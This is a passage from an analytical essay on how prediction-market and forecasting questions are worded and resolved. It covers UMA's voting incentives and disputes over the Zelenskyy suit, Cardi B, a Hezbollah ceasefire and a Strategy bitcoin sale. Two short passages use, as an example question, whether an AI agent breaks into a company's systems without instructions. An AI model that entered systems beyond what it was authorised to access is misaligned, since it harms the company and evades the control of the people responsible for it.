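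Generating questions from a data series with a template avoids much of the drafting work. The current value serves as the threshold, so nobody has to choose one, and an author who checks the template has checked the wording of every question it produces. But someone must already be recording the subject as a series and must keep doing so until the question resolves. That excludes most one-off events, such as whether a court will strike down a particular law, whether one government will recognise another, or whether an AI agent broke into a company without instructions. An author can use a template to ask whether riots in a country will increase, but not why the number changed or whether the riots will bring down the government.

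Some judgement is also still needed, though it is less visible. ACLED's researchers have to decide which events were riots before the program can count them. For subjects that no data series covers, ForecastBench takes questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people have written the criteria and chosen other kinds of source.

### Documents and news reports

If there is no suitable number, an author can name a document. Polymarket Guide describes a rule for Polymarket questions about US executive orders. The order must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, by noon Eastern time on the day after the deadline. Otherwise the answer is No, even if the president signed the order in time. Voters have insisted on the Register even when the White House website already had a reliable count. The rule makes the answer easy to check, but forecasters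 have to predict the publication delay as well as what the president will do.

A named source can also give a clear answer that is false. *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, an article on the crypto news site Protos, describes a Polymarket question on whether the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body linked to Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules relied on the total shown by a particular tracking website. The site showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the figure was based on lies from the department. Under Metaculus' default, an administrator could have rejected the tracker as inadequate. If the question was about the total the tracker showed, the false figure was enough for Yes.

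Public statements are even riskier sources. Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, such as when a losing presidential candidate will concede, because people under pressure often speak vaguely. It makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms.

Many Polymarket rules also accept "a consensus of credible reporting". This protects a question against one outlet's mistake, or against an agency that stays silent, as the US Department of Defense did over the North Korean missile. But it leaves open which outlets are credible, how many must agree, and whether they can settle the question before an official result. Polymarket Guide compares two cases from 2025. The rules for the Detroit Grand Prix named the racing organisation IndyCar and also allowed a consensus, yet voters rejected an answer based on news reports and insisted on IndyCar's confirmation.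 The rules for the Democratic primary for mayor of New York had a similar clause, but nobody disputed an answer based on news reports.

### A sale in May, disclosed in June

A reporting standard also needs a deadline, which may differ from the deadline for the event. Confusion between the two deadlines decided the Polymarket question "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?", which drew more than $60 million in trading. MicroStrategy, now called Strategy, holds a very large amount of Bitcoin, and its executive chairman, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* notes that the company had last sold some in December 2022 and bought the same amount back two days later. But on the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Saylor said that the company would probably sell some to pay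 a dividend.

Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million. This was only 0.0038% of its holdings, but the question asked about "any". The company disclosed the sale on June 1, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that gave its position as of 4 p.m. on May 31. The sale therefore took place before the question's cutoff of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on May 31, but the public learned of it afterwards.

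Trading was still open, and according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, a 20-year-old student in London named Hunter Guo saw the disclosure and bought thousands of Yes contracts, which looked almost certain to pay. Polymarket then published "additional context", explaining that neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor a consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Guo's contracts lost their value within seconds, costing him $35,000.

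A user proposed No as the answer before anyone had noticed the filing. Other users disputed that proposal and then a second proposal of No. The question went to a vote among holders of UMA, a crypto token that gives larger holders more votes, and the final answer was No.

The wording favours Yes. The title is about whether the company "sells" by a date, and Protos reports that the rules referred explicitly to when the sale occurred, not when anyone announced it. The earthquake precedent also supports Yes, since an event could count there even if the data arrived a week later.

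The best argument for No is that a market has to end. If a disclosure at any later time could count, nobody could safely pay the holders of No, because evidence of a secret sale might emerge years later. Polymarket's precedents also allow an answer to stand if the evidence supported it when someone proposed it, which might apply to the first No. But the need to end a market justifies only some deadline for evidence, not one at the same minute as the deadline for the event. A shared deadline would exclude a sale on the afternoon of Sunday, May 31, unless news of it came out that night.

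The note and the vote turned a question about what Strategy did into one about what the public knew by midnight. Either question could have been reasonable, but the title described only what Strategy did. One sentence in the original rules could have settled the matter, for example by accepting any sale the company confirmed by June 14.

### A named judge

When no feed, figure, document or body of reporting would settle a question, the criteria can name a person or group whose opinion decides it. Metaculus calls this a Resolution Council and reserves it for questions it thinks could be among the top 1% on the site for impact. A council is meant to make an ambiguous resolution less likely. For instance, it could decide whether an AI acted independently even if no published account used the word "independently".

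Naming a judge settles who will answer the question, but not how they will interpret its terms. If a named judge is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement, who might interpret a term such as "independently" differently. A forecaster on a question due to resolve in 2040 may therefore have to predict the opinion of someone whose name isn't yet in the criteria.

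## Choosing who resolves the question and how they read the text

Most questions name no judge, so the platform's usual arrangement determines who applies the criteria.

### Four arrangements

On Metaculus, administrators resolve all public questions except a few important ones, which a Resolution Council handles. In competitions, some of which offer cash prizes, Metaculus decides every resolution "at its sole discretion". Its employees and their immediate families cannot enter, so the staff who apply the criteria can't win a prize by reading them in a particular way. Metaculus can correct a mistaken resolution later, but its general policy is not to change prizes after announcing the winners.

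Kalshi also settles disputes itself, as The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026. The company interprets contracts under its own rules, which should help it treat similar cases alike, but a trader who loses may suspect that it chose the reading that suited its business. According to CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026), Kalshi accounted for $141.9 billion of the $194.1 billion in contracts traded on prediction markets in the third quarter of 2026, so its readings now affect most of the industry's trading.

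On Manifold, the author of a question usually resolves it. The author knows best what the question was meant to ask, so the resolution can match that intent even if the criteria are poor. But other traders have only the text and the author's comments to go on, and an author who has bet on the question has a reason to favour one side. These problems are easier to tolerate with play money.

Polymarket's own staff resolved disputes in its early years. In early 2022, when it settled with a US regulator over alleged rule violations, the company began handing disputes to UMA, an outside service whose token holders vote on them. Accuracy was not the only consideration, because relying on a diffuse group of token holders also supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation, according to The Wall Street Journal. UMA resolves questions on Polymarket's international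 platform, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. That platform had about 9% of the industry's volume in the third quarter, and some of that volume came from short-term price contracts that a Chainlink feed settles without a vote. Polymarket has also overruled UMA on rare occasions.

### From a proposal to a vote

In the current documentation from Polymarket and UMA, a disputed question goes through these steps:

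1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Polymarket describes this as open to anyone, although UMA also has a page called "Default Proposer Whitelist", which suggests that some requests accept proposals only from an approved list.
2. Other people have two hours to dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the question resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward, which Polymarket Guide puts at $2.
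3. A first dispute cancels the request and opens a new one with the same data. Someone makes a second proposal, and people can dispute that too.
4. A second dispute leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which people post evidence on the chat service Discord.
5. Token holders vote. They must first have staked their tokens, which means depositing them with UMA, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. As UMA's *Voting* sets out, they have 24 hours to submit an encrypted vote and another 24 to reveal it.
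6. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens take part and holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it. Otherwise the vote moves to another round. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters may delete a request that has moved on four times.

A disputed resolution takes four to six days, compared with about two hours for an undisputed one. These terms may change. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a version for Polymarket in which the bond and the challenge window can vary within set limits, and only an approved party can finalise an undisputed answer.

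The bonds discourage guessing. A proposer who gains $2 for a correct answer and loses $750 for a wrong one has to be right about 99.7% of the time to break even, if someone disputes every error. A successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750, so disputing pays only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning. These figures exclude bets on the question itself, and a trader with $50,000 at stake may risk $750 on a weak dispute to get a second hearing.

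The other half of the losing bond goes to UMA. As 0xkowloon explains in *Market Resolution*, this stops a dishonest proposer from escaping punishment. If disputers received the whole bond, a proposer about to be caught could quickly dispute the false answer from another account and recover all the money.

The bonds don't help when nobody notices an error in time. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written to explain how a baseball market on the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly, points out that the system assumes someone is available to dispute an incorrect proposal. With a two-hour dispute window, a false answer can become final overnight.

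### Voting against one's own reading

UMA takes 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote and divides it among those who voted for the winning answer, in proportion to their stakes. A vote counts as wrong if it differs from the result, since UMA has no separate record of the truth to check votes against.

Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and is 90% sure, after reading the criteria, that the correct answer is Yes, but thinks from the debate on Discord that No has a 90% chance of winning. Suppose also that whichever answer wins will get 80% of the staked tokens and the other will get 20%. A voter who votes for the losing answer loses 0.1% of their stake, or 10 tokens. A voter who votes for the winning answer earns a share of the penalties equal to 0.1% × 20/80 of their stake, or 2.5 tokens.

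| The voter's choice | If No wins (90%) | If Yes wins (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote No | +2.5 | −10 | +1.25 |
| Vote Yes | −10 | +2.5 | −8.75 |
| Do not vote | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The voter does best by voting No. Their 90% confidence in Yes doesn't affect the choice, because the payment depends only on what other people do. In this example, voting No is better whenever the voter thinks No is more likely than not to win.

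UMA openly states in its *FAQs* that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority". Nobody can see the other votes until the reveal, so each voter has to look for the answer on which others will converge, which game theorists call a Schelling point. UMA argues that among informed people who can't coordinate, the truth is the natural Schelling point. That is convincing for a question such as who won the Super Bowl, but much less so when the text has two reasonable readings, because voters then need some other way to guess how the majority will vote. They might look to the known opinion of a large holder, or to a note from Polymarket like the one that preceded the vote on Strategy's bitcoin sale.

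A lopsided result is therefore weak evidence that most voters found the winning reading more convincing. The Wall Street Journal describes a trader, Garrick Wilhelm, who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a cease-fire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the voting tokens went to the view that the truce covered Hezbollah. Some of those voters may have been persuaded by the text, while others may have voted that way because they expected No to lose, and the two groups can't be told apart by their votes.

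The penalty may matter very little to voters who have also bet on the question. Someone whose staked tokens are worth $100,000 loses $100 by voting with the minority. If they also hold 5,000 Yes contracts, a Yes resolution is worth $5,000 more to them than a No, so even a small chance of changing the result could outweigh the penalty. The rule therefore most influences voters who have no other reason to prefer either answer.

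UMA replies that its main protection is the token's price, rather than the penalty. Voters have to wait seven days to withdraw their stakes, and UMA expects the price to collapse before then if they corrupt a result. This would deter voters from reporting an obviously false result, such as the wrong Super Bowl winner. But when the wording is ambiguous, voters can choose the reading that pays them and defend it in good faith, or appear to, so there may be no scandal to lower the price.

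UMA also claims that an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens. Its voting rule requires 65% of staked tokens, which is fewer unless every holder stakes. Holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens can block a result by keeping every answer below the threshold.

### Who votes at UMA

The Wall Street Journal compared blockchain records of UMA votes with Polymarket accounts over the year before its report. It linked at least 60% of active voters to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. UMA's rules allow this. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes.

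James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the newspaper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. Polymarket, which has a data partnership with the newspaper's publisher, said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote.

The figures establish that conflicts of interest are common, but they don't show how often one changed an answer. A dispute would count among the 300 even if only one voter had a conflict, with a few tokens and a $10 bet. On the other hand, most voters are anonymous, and the count would miss anyone whose trading account the newspaper could not link to their tokens. A more informative figure would be how often the voters with a stake had enough tokens to decide the result. Crypto Valley Journal mentions one case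 that comes close, in which a single actor used 25% of the voting power in March 2025 to settle a $7 million contract in a way the publication calls questionable.

A startup called UMA.rocks lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee. It cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders treat its position as a sign of how the whole vote will go. If other voters do the same, the penalty gives it more influence than its 8% of the votes. In April 2026 the startup dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of earlier market manipulation. He denied the allegations but acknowledged routinely betting on disputes he helped resolve.

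Scout defended the practice by saying that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those with one have a reason to study it. This is partly right, because a voter with no bet and a stake of a few thousand tokens has little reason to read long rules and a Discord debate. But bettors gain from researching how to win the vote, and only sometimes from researching what the criteria mean. Traders' evidence would still be useful if they could submit it without voting. Metaculus' competitions are closer to that arrangement, since forecasters can argue in the comments but staff decide.

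According to Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, a lawsuit now alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

### The letter and the spirit

Even an honest and careful resolver needs a method for interpreting the question's text. Metaculus compares the text to a legal contract, so it follows the written criteria "whenever possible". If they don't cover what happened, the site prefers to close the question without scoring it.

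Metaculus still uses common sense. Its example is a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. The question is clearly about a future detonation, even though two occurred in 1945. A real question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations was harder to interpret, because the feature already existed, unknown to the author. Metaculus could have asked what the author would have wanted to know instead, but it took the question to be about the first introduction and resolved it as ambiguous.

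On Polymarket, the title describes the question and the rules determine how it resolves, so resolution also officially starts with the text. In practice, voters consider what Polymarket Guide calls the "spirit" of a market, or how a reasonable participant would have understood it when it opened. If a market asks whether someone ate a sandwich, a hot dog doesn't count, even if some definitions of a sandwich include it. The spirit can also broaden a question. In a market on whether Donald Trump would give someone a nickname, anything that clearly worked as a nickname could count, even if it didn't resemble the examples in the rules.

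These examples are easy because nearly everyone would give the same answer. Questions are harder to resolve when participants disagree about what a word covers, as they did over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. Earlier decisions can help. When a market asked whether Elon Musk would leave the Department of Government Efficiency, some people could argue that he had never formally joined, but an earlier market had already resolved that he had. Following earlier decisions makes the reading more predictable for traders who know them, but less predictable for someone who has read only the current rules.

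### The case for stated principles

In *Systematizing Epistemics*, the policy researcher David Manheim argues for using intent more deliberately and compares forecasting with accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, which make statements easier to compare but leave loopholes whenever someone invents a new financial instrument. International accounting relies more on general principles, such as consistency and good faith, and leaves accountants to work out the details. Rules suit people who don't trust whoever makes the decisions or who want to know the result in advance, while principles work better when something unexpected happens.

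According to Manheim, forecasters want clear rules, while readers and sponsors want an answer to what they were asking. A question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020 might have been clear to forecasters but mainly measured how fast a country could produce tests. Manheim wants platforms to state the principles they use to write and interpret questions, including a preference, like Metaculus' default, for facts about the world over facts about what a source reports.

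Manheim illustrates the tradeoff with a bill in Congress. "Will Democrats pass H.R.2280 and receive 51 votes in the Senate?" is precise, but it would not count the same measure if Congress passed it as part of another bill. Asking whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280" that limits straw purchases of firearms (buying a gun on behalf of someone else) is closer to what people care about but harder to resolve, because a bill might do only some of this. Manheim concedes that under Metaculus' existing approach the narrow version would probably be the better question.

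One reader replied that Manheim's principles themselves call for well-specified criteria, so most questions would still depend on rules and little would change at Metaculus. The reader also thought that the harm from uncertainty about how a question would resolve outweighed the benefit of a more faithful resolution. They had become less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of a market on the US election.

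Manheim answered with a narrower proposal, that intent should decide between readings only when the wording is ambiguous. This rule is sensible, and it would not change how the North Korean missile contract resolved, since the contract's rules clearly required confirmation from the Department of Defense. But it would also leave every unnoticed mismatch between wording and intent uncorrected, because the wording in those cases is clear.

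The reader objected that people disagree about what is clear. One question had seemed completely unambiguous to the reader and to its author, but another forecaster found it unclear. The Strategy dispute has the same difficulty. If "sells by May 31" is clear, the sale makes the answer Yes. If the missing deadline for evidence makes the rules ambiguous, a resolver may consider what traders expected, and the argument starts again. Manheim's rule moves some of the disagreement to the earlier step of deciding whether the text is clear, where a resolver with a preferred answer can still influence the result.

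How far a resolver should be allowed to follow a question's intent therefore depends on who the resolver is. Manheim's point about trust favours strict rules where the decision-makers are anonymous and may have bet on the result. UMA's voters fit that description, yet they are the ones who appeal to the spirit of a market. A literal reading would at least let outsiders check their decision against the text. It would be safer to give Metaculus' administrators more discretion, since they can't enter the competitions they judge, but they lean towards the text out of fairness to forecasters. An author on Manifold can follow the intent most closely, provided the traders know the author well enough to predict how they will interpret it.

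The AI break-in question ends with a clause telling the resolver to consider the question's purpose in cases the rules don't cover. This clause would have different effects on Metaculus and Polymarket. Suppose an agent read private files that a company had left online without a password. A Metaculus administrator might reason that the question was about agents entering other people's systems uninvited, and resolve it Yes. On Polymarket, holders of Yes would quote the clause to make the same argument, and holders of No would reply that the rule about getting past a restriction already covers the case. Some of these holders could then vote on the resolution.

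## Judging disputes in which the wording and the intent came apart

People in a dispute usually know which answer they want before they read the rules closely. Someone with no money on the result can start from the text and the facts and leave the answer until last. The following steps work for most cases:

1. Quote the operative words, meaning the few words on which the answer depends, from the market's own rules. Titles and news reports often paraphrase them.
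2. List the facts that nobody contests. This shows whether the two sides disagree about what happened or only about what to call it.
3. State each reading as a full sentence and work out which answer it gives on those facts. If every reading gives the same answer, there is nothing to judge.
4. Ask which reading the text supports. A good reading leaves no clause without a function and adds no condition that the author left out. If two readings are still about equal, look at the intent and at earlier decisions.
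5. Ask whether a better text was available when the question opened, using only what its author could have known then.

The fourth step uses intent as a tie-breaker, the narrower version of David Manheim's proposal. It also helps to state the losing side's strongest case before deciding, because an official result makes the winning reading look more natural than it did during trading. The fifth step distinguishes a bad decision from a bad question. A resolver may choose the better reading of a badly worded question, and people who relied on the other reading can still have a fair complaint.

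### A suit at the NATO summit

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, stopped wearing suits when Russia began its full-scale invasion in 2022. At the White House on February 28, 2025, a reporter asked why he wasn't wearing one, and he replied that he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit, but the remark made an ordinary suit a sign of peace. The guide calls betting on the suit "essentially a leveraged bet on peace", and a Yes contract cost about 6 cents through April.

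Polymarket ran two markets on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit. According to Struct, the first covered April 17 to May 31, 2025, and the second, which led to the famous dispute, covered May 22 to June 30. Reports of the second market's trading volume range from $14 million to $275 million, largely because they date from different days. Even after it closed, Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* showed $242.2 million while Struct showed $275 million, so the two sites seem to count trades differently. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, more than 57% of the volume came in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then the photographs were public, so these traders were betting on how the market would be resolved rather than on what Zelenskyy would wear.

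Both markets were to resolve Yes if Zelenskyy was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" in the period. Both named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source, and neither defined a suit.

At the NATO summit in The Hague on June 24, Zelenskyy wore a matching black jacket and trousers with a collared shirt and no tie, and these facts were hardly disputed. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* quotes headlines from the BBC and the New York Post that called the outfit a suit, and DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reports that most outlets covering the event did the same. Polymarket Guide says he had worn the same outfit in Berlin on May 28, yet the first market had resolved No.

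At least three readings were available:

- Zelenskyy wore what most people picture when they hear the word "suit". This probably gives No.
- Zelenskyy wore clothes that meet a technical definition of a suit. This gives Yes.
- Zelenskyy wore clothes that credible outlets called a suit. This also gives Yes.

A menswear expert told Wired, as quoted in The Defiant, that the outfit "meets the technical definition" but that most people would not think of it as a suit. The headlines are some evidence against the second claim, since they were written for ordinary readers.

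UMA's voters chose No. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, made the best argument for Yes. He wrote that the question was whether the media considered the outfit a suit, regardless of what voters thought. The rules did not define "suit" and named media reporting as the only authority. The first market's No on the Berlin outfit doesn't defeat this argument, because that outfit got little coverage. If reporting decides, the same clothes could resolve No in May and Yes in June without inconsistency. The second market also opened before the first had ended, so its earliest buyers had no ruling to go by.

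Supporters of No could answer that a resolution source is normally evidence of a fact, and that nobody disputed what Zelenskyy wore. A headline writer who uses the word "suit" is not ruling on whether the outfit counts as one. On this view, voters had to decide what the word meant, and Polymarket Guide confirms that earlier markets can inform how they understand a later one. This argument is serious, but it takes the meaning of "suit" from outside the rules when the rules already indicated where to find it. The text therefore supports Yes, though only modestly, while the intent supports No, because the war had not ended and Zelenskyy had not gone back to his old clothes.

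The market's author could have written clearer rules. By May 22 the author could have known about one doubtful outfit, the black field jacket that Zelenskyy wore to Pope Francis's funeral in April, although most traders agreed that it was not a suit. If the rules had defined a suit as a matching jacket and trousers, worn with a collared shirt and a tie, his outfit in The Hague would clearly have resolved the market No, or Yes without the tie requirement. Polymarket later used a title of this kind for a market that ended No, archived as Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?* Anyone who mainly wanted to know about peace would still have done better to ask about a ceasefire.

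### Cardi B on the porch

Kalshi and Polymarket offered contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show on February 8, 2026, which Bad Bunny headlined. She appeared on a porch with the singers Karol G and Young Miko and the actors Jessica Alba and Pedro Pascal, and danced. Cohen reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (2026) that it was unclear whether she was singing along. According to the law firm Steptoe, she mouthed the lyrics but had no microphone and played no instrument.

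Kalshi had defined its terms at length, but the definitions conflicted. The rules, as reproduced in Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?*, include dancing as an example of performing. Further down, they list "Dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" among the things that are not a performance.

Kalshi declared the case ambiguous and settled the contracts at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. These add up to a dollar, so Kalshi kept none of the stakes, but each trader's profit or loss depended on the price they had paid. A hundred Yes contracts returned $26, which was a profit for someone who had paid 10 cents each and a loss of $34 for someone who had paid 60. One holder of Yes complained to the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and asked for $3,700. Steptoe reports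 that the regulator stayed out of the dispute and stressed that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

A reader of Event Horizon made the most careful case for Yes. The rules require that the person appear on stage or in the broadcast, perform ("including dancing"), and be either a scheduled performer or a guest in another artist's performance. Cardi B met all three conditions. The reader argued that the list of things that are not a performance applies only to the last condition, where it determines whether the other artist gave a performance, as Bad Bunny obviously did.

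This reading makes the two passages consistent, but it doesn't fit the rest of the list. Other entries exclude someone who is "in the audience without performing" or whose music is played without them. Those entries can only be about the person named in the contract, so the entry on dancing must be too. The rules also count guest appearances in which the person "performs vocals or instruments", which would be a strange condition if dancing were enough. Kalshi's text therefore supports No more than Yes, if Cardi B did not sing.

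Holders of No also had a complaint. Kalshi said in its own notice that celebrities who danced in the background "but did not visibly sing or play an instrument" had not performed. If that described Cardi B, each No contract should have paid a dollar, but holders received 74 cents. The notice makes sense only if Kalshi was unsure whether moving her lips counted as visibly singing, a narrower question than whether dancing counted.

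Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. That principle is a weak reason for Kalshi to have paid Yes in full, because traders on these markets bet against one another. The money would have come from holders of No, who did not write the rules either.

Polymarket's rules had the opposite weakness. They required that Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the show but left "performs" undefined. They named the footage as the main source and also allowed a consensus of credible reporting. Someone proposed Yes, others disputed it, and the market resolved Yes. The strongest argument for No is that if Cardi B performed by joining in on the porch, Alba and Pascal may have performed too, and few viewers would say they did. Holders of Yes could reply that dancing on camera in a halftime show is a performance in plain English, especially when a professional entertainer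 does it. The words "live and in person" exclude a recording but don't settle whether a background role counts. The text doesn't clearly support either side, but No seems closer to the intent, because most people who asked whether a rapper would perform probably wanted to know whether she would do a song.

Because the two markets worded their criteria differently, someone who held one Yes contract on Polymarket and one No contract on Kalshi received $1.74. Someone who held No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi received only 26 cents, although that pair would have looked like a safe hedge to anyone who read only the titles.

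Kalshi could have fixed its rules before the game by deleting "dancing" from the definition. The rules were a template with blanks for the performer and the event. They already covered guest appearances, so whoever wrote them had considered cameos but had not compared that passage with the definition. Polymarket needed a line such as "Performing means using a microphone or playing an instrument during the broadcast." That line would exclude a professional dancer, which is acceptable in a question about a rapper but not in a template. Steptoe advises platforms to test their contracts against surprise appearances and partial participation before trading starts, and either test would have caught this case.

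### A truce with the Lebanese government

In April 2026, Polymarket had markets on whether Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, would agree to a ceasefire by various dates. Struct counts $130 million of trading on the April 18 contract alone. Accrue's *Israel x Hezbollah ceasefire by...?* shows only $20.2 million for all six dates, but almost half of that came in the preceding 24 hours, so the page probably predates the end of trading.

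The rules were about 200 words long. They required the agreement to be official, public and a "mutually agreed halt in direct military engagement, between Israel and Hezbollah". Informal understandings and unilateral pauses did not count. The market would resolve on official statements from the Israeli government and Hezbollah, but "a wide consensus of credible media reporting" that they had reached an official agreement would also be enough.

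On April 16, a ten-day truce between Israel and the Lebanese government was announced, The Wall Street Journal reported. Everyone agreed that there was a truce and that Hezbollah was distinct from the government that had accepted it, but they disagreed about whether the question required Hezbollah to be a party.

The grammar allows both answers. If "between Israel and Hezbollah" describes the agreement, those two have to make it. If the phrase describes the military engagement, the fighting has to be between those two, but someone else could agree to stop it on Hezbollah's behalf. The comma before "between" favours the first interpretation. A later sentence in the same rules, about broader peace deals, has almost the same phrase without the comma.

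The losing side, which held No, had a good case that didn't depend on punctuation. A halt is "mutually agreed" when the fighting sides agree to it. The rules named Hezbollah's own statements as evidence, which would be odd if its agreement were unnecessary. The clause on media reporting allows different evidence of an agreement, but it doesn't change who has to agree. If it did, a deal with one party could count as a deal with another because of a few careless headlines.

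Supporters of Yes could point out that the media clause begins with "However" and doesn't mention the parties again, so it looks like a separate route to Yes. They may also have had some evidence that Hezbollah had accepted the truce. *Hezbollah's Ceasefire Commitment and Market Implications* (Miller, 2026) reported on April 17 that the group's members of parliament had signalled a cautious commitment, with conditions that included an end to Israeli attacks. A short market commentary is weak support for an important fact, and a conditional commitment falls short of an agreement. Still, the report came a day before the April 18 deadline and would make the No reading less secure.

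On balance the wording leans towards No, but the intent leans towards Yes, since most people who asked the question wanted to know whether a deal would stop the fighting. UMA's voters chose Yes. In the suit market they had also followed the apparent intent over the more natural reading of the rules, and chosen No. A trader who expected voters to read the rules literally would have lost both times. Expecting them to follow the intent would not have been safe either, because the Cardi B market doesn't fit this pattern.

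Polymarket's next attempt had the same problem. The rules in Accrue's *Israel x Hezbollah Ceasefire extended by...?* describe the April 16 truce as an agreement "between Israel and Hezbollah", yet they require both to confirm an extension unless an overwhelming media consensus confirms it. A later version, in Orrery's *Israel announces Lebanon ceasefire extension by...?*, relies on the Israeli government's statements and "will not require confirmation from Hezbollah". This version is much easier to resolve, but it is a different question, because it would resolve Yes even if Israel announced an extension and Hezbollah rejected it and kept firing.

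The author could have anticipated the difficulty before April, because the ceasefire of November 2024 was also an agreement between Israel and Lebanon that Hezbollah did not sign. One more sentence would have resolved it: "An agreement between Israel and the Lebanese government counts if it commits Israel to stop fighting Hezbollah, whether or not Hezbollah endorses it." To exclude such agreements, the author could have written "does not count" instead.

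### A departure by death

Kalshi offered contracts on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would leave office before March 1, 2026. US and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. Kalshi settled the market under a "death carve-out", a clause that treats death differently from other ways of leaving office (Chepkova, 2026, *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*). On March 5, traders filed a proposed class action, Risch v. KalshiEX, in a federal court in California. The $54 million that some headlines attach to the lawsuit is the size of the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026).

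A clause that sets death apart is hard to read in two ways, so the traders' better argument is about which terms they had accepted. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after ‘death carveout’* reports the complaint's argument that, with US warships near Iran, death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, and that Kalshi knew it. Excluding the most likely route to Yes changes the question more than typical fine print does. The complaint also alleges that Kalshi didn't adequately disclose the clause until after news of the death had spread, and that it kept the market open on February 28 as reports of strikes accumulated.

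Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that the clause "keeps the rules simple" and promised to reimburse all fees. A stronger defence is that a market shouldn't pay people for someone's death. Metaculus avoids questions that could reward a harmful act for much the same reason. If the clause was in the rules when traders bought, the text supports Kalshi. But the title should have included the exception, which would have taken one more word: "Will Khamenei leave office alive before March 1?"

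### Sorting the causes

One can find the cause of a dispute by correcting only one part of the text and checking whether the disagreement remains.

Defining "suit" would settle the dispute in the suit market, and defining "performs" would settle the one in Polymarket's market on Cardi B. Both disputes arose because the word was vague, with no agreed boundary for the case that occurred. A formal query would have needed the same missing definition. Adding text does not always help, since Kalshi's rules defined "performs" twice and would have been clearer with less.

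A better definition of "ceasefire" would not have resolved the ceasefire dispute, because the rules already excluded humanitarian pauses, tactical stand-downs and plans for future talks. Their author had considered many ways the fighting might stop but only one pair of parties who might agree to stop it. Naming the wrong party is harder to notice than a vague word because the sentence looks precise. A careful editor can see that "suit" is undefined without knowing anything about Ukraine, but needs to know something about Lebanon to see that Hezbollah might not sign.

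All three Polymarket disputes involved an unclear evidence standard. The phrase "a consensus of credible reporting" can mean that news reports prove what happened, or that they also decide what to call it. In the suit market, the answer depended on which meaning applied, so clarifying the phrase would have ended the dispute even with "suit" undefined. In the ceasefire market, it was unclear whether reports could replace Hezbollah's agreement or only its announcement. In the Strategy dispute, the only problem was a missing deadline for evidence, with no vague predicate or wrong party involved. Sometimes the standard itself contains a vague word. The Wall Street Journal mentions a market on whether a livestreamer known as Clavicular would announce that he and his partner were expecting a child. He did, and traders argued over whether the announcement was "credible", as the rules required.

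The Khamenei dispute had a different cause from these: the contract's title covered more than its rules did. The exception in the rules seems to have been clear enough to anyone who found it.

The evidence standard is probably the easiest of these faults to fix, because Polymarket reuses the same phrase from market to market. Adding "Reports are evidence of what happened and do not define the terms of this question", or a sentence saying the opposite, would settle the standard's role in every market that uses the phrase. Vague predicates and wrong parties have to be found one question at a time.

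## Clarifying or annulling a question after it has opened

Forecasters sometimes notice a fault in the criteria while a question is still open. Whoever runs the question can leave the text alone and hope the problem case never occurs, issue a clarification (a note that adds to or explains the criteria after forecasting has begun), or annul the question, which closes it without an answer or scores. Some platforms can also resolve a question to a percentage, or resolve it again later if the first answer was wrong. Because people have already made forecasts based on one reading or another, almost any choice, including doing nothing, puts someone at a disadvantage.

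### When a clarification is fair

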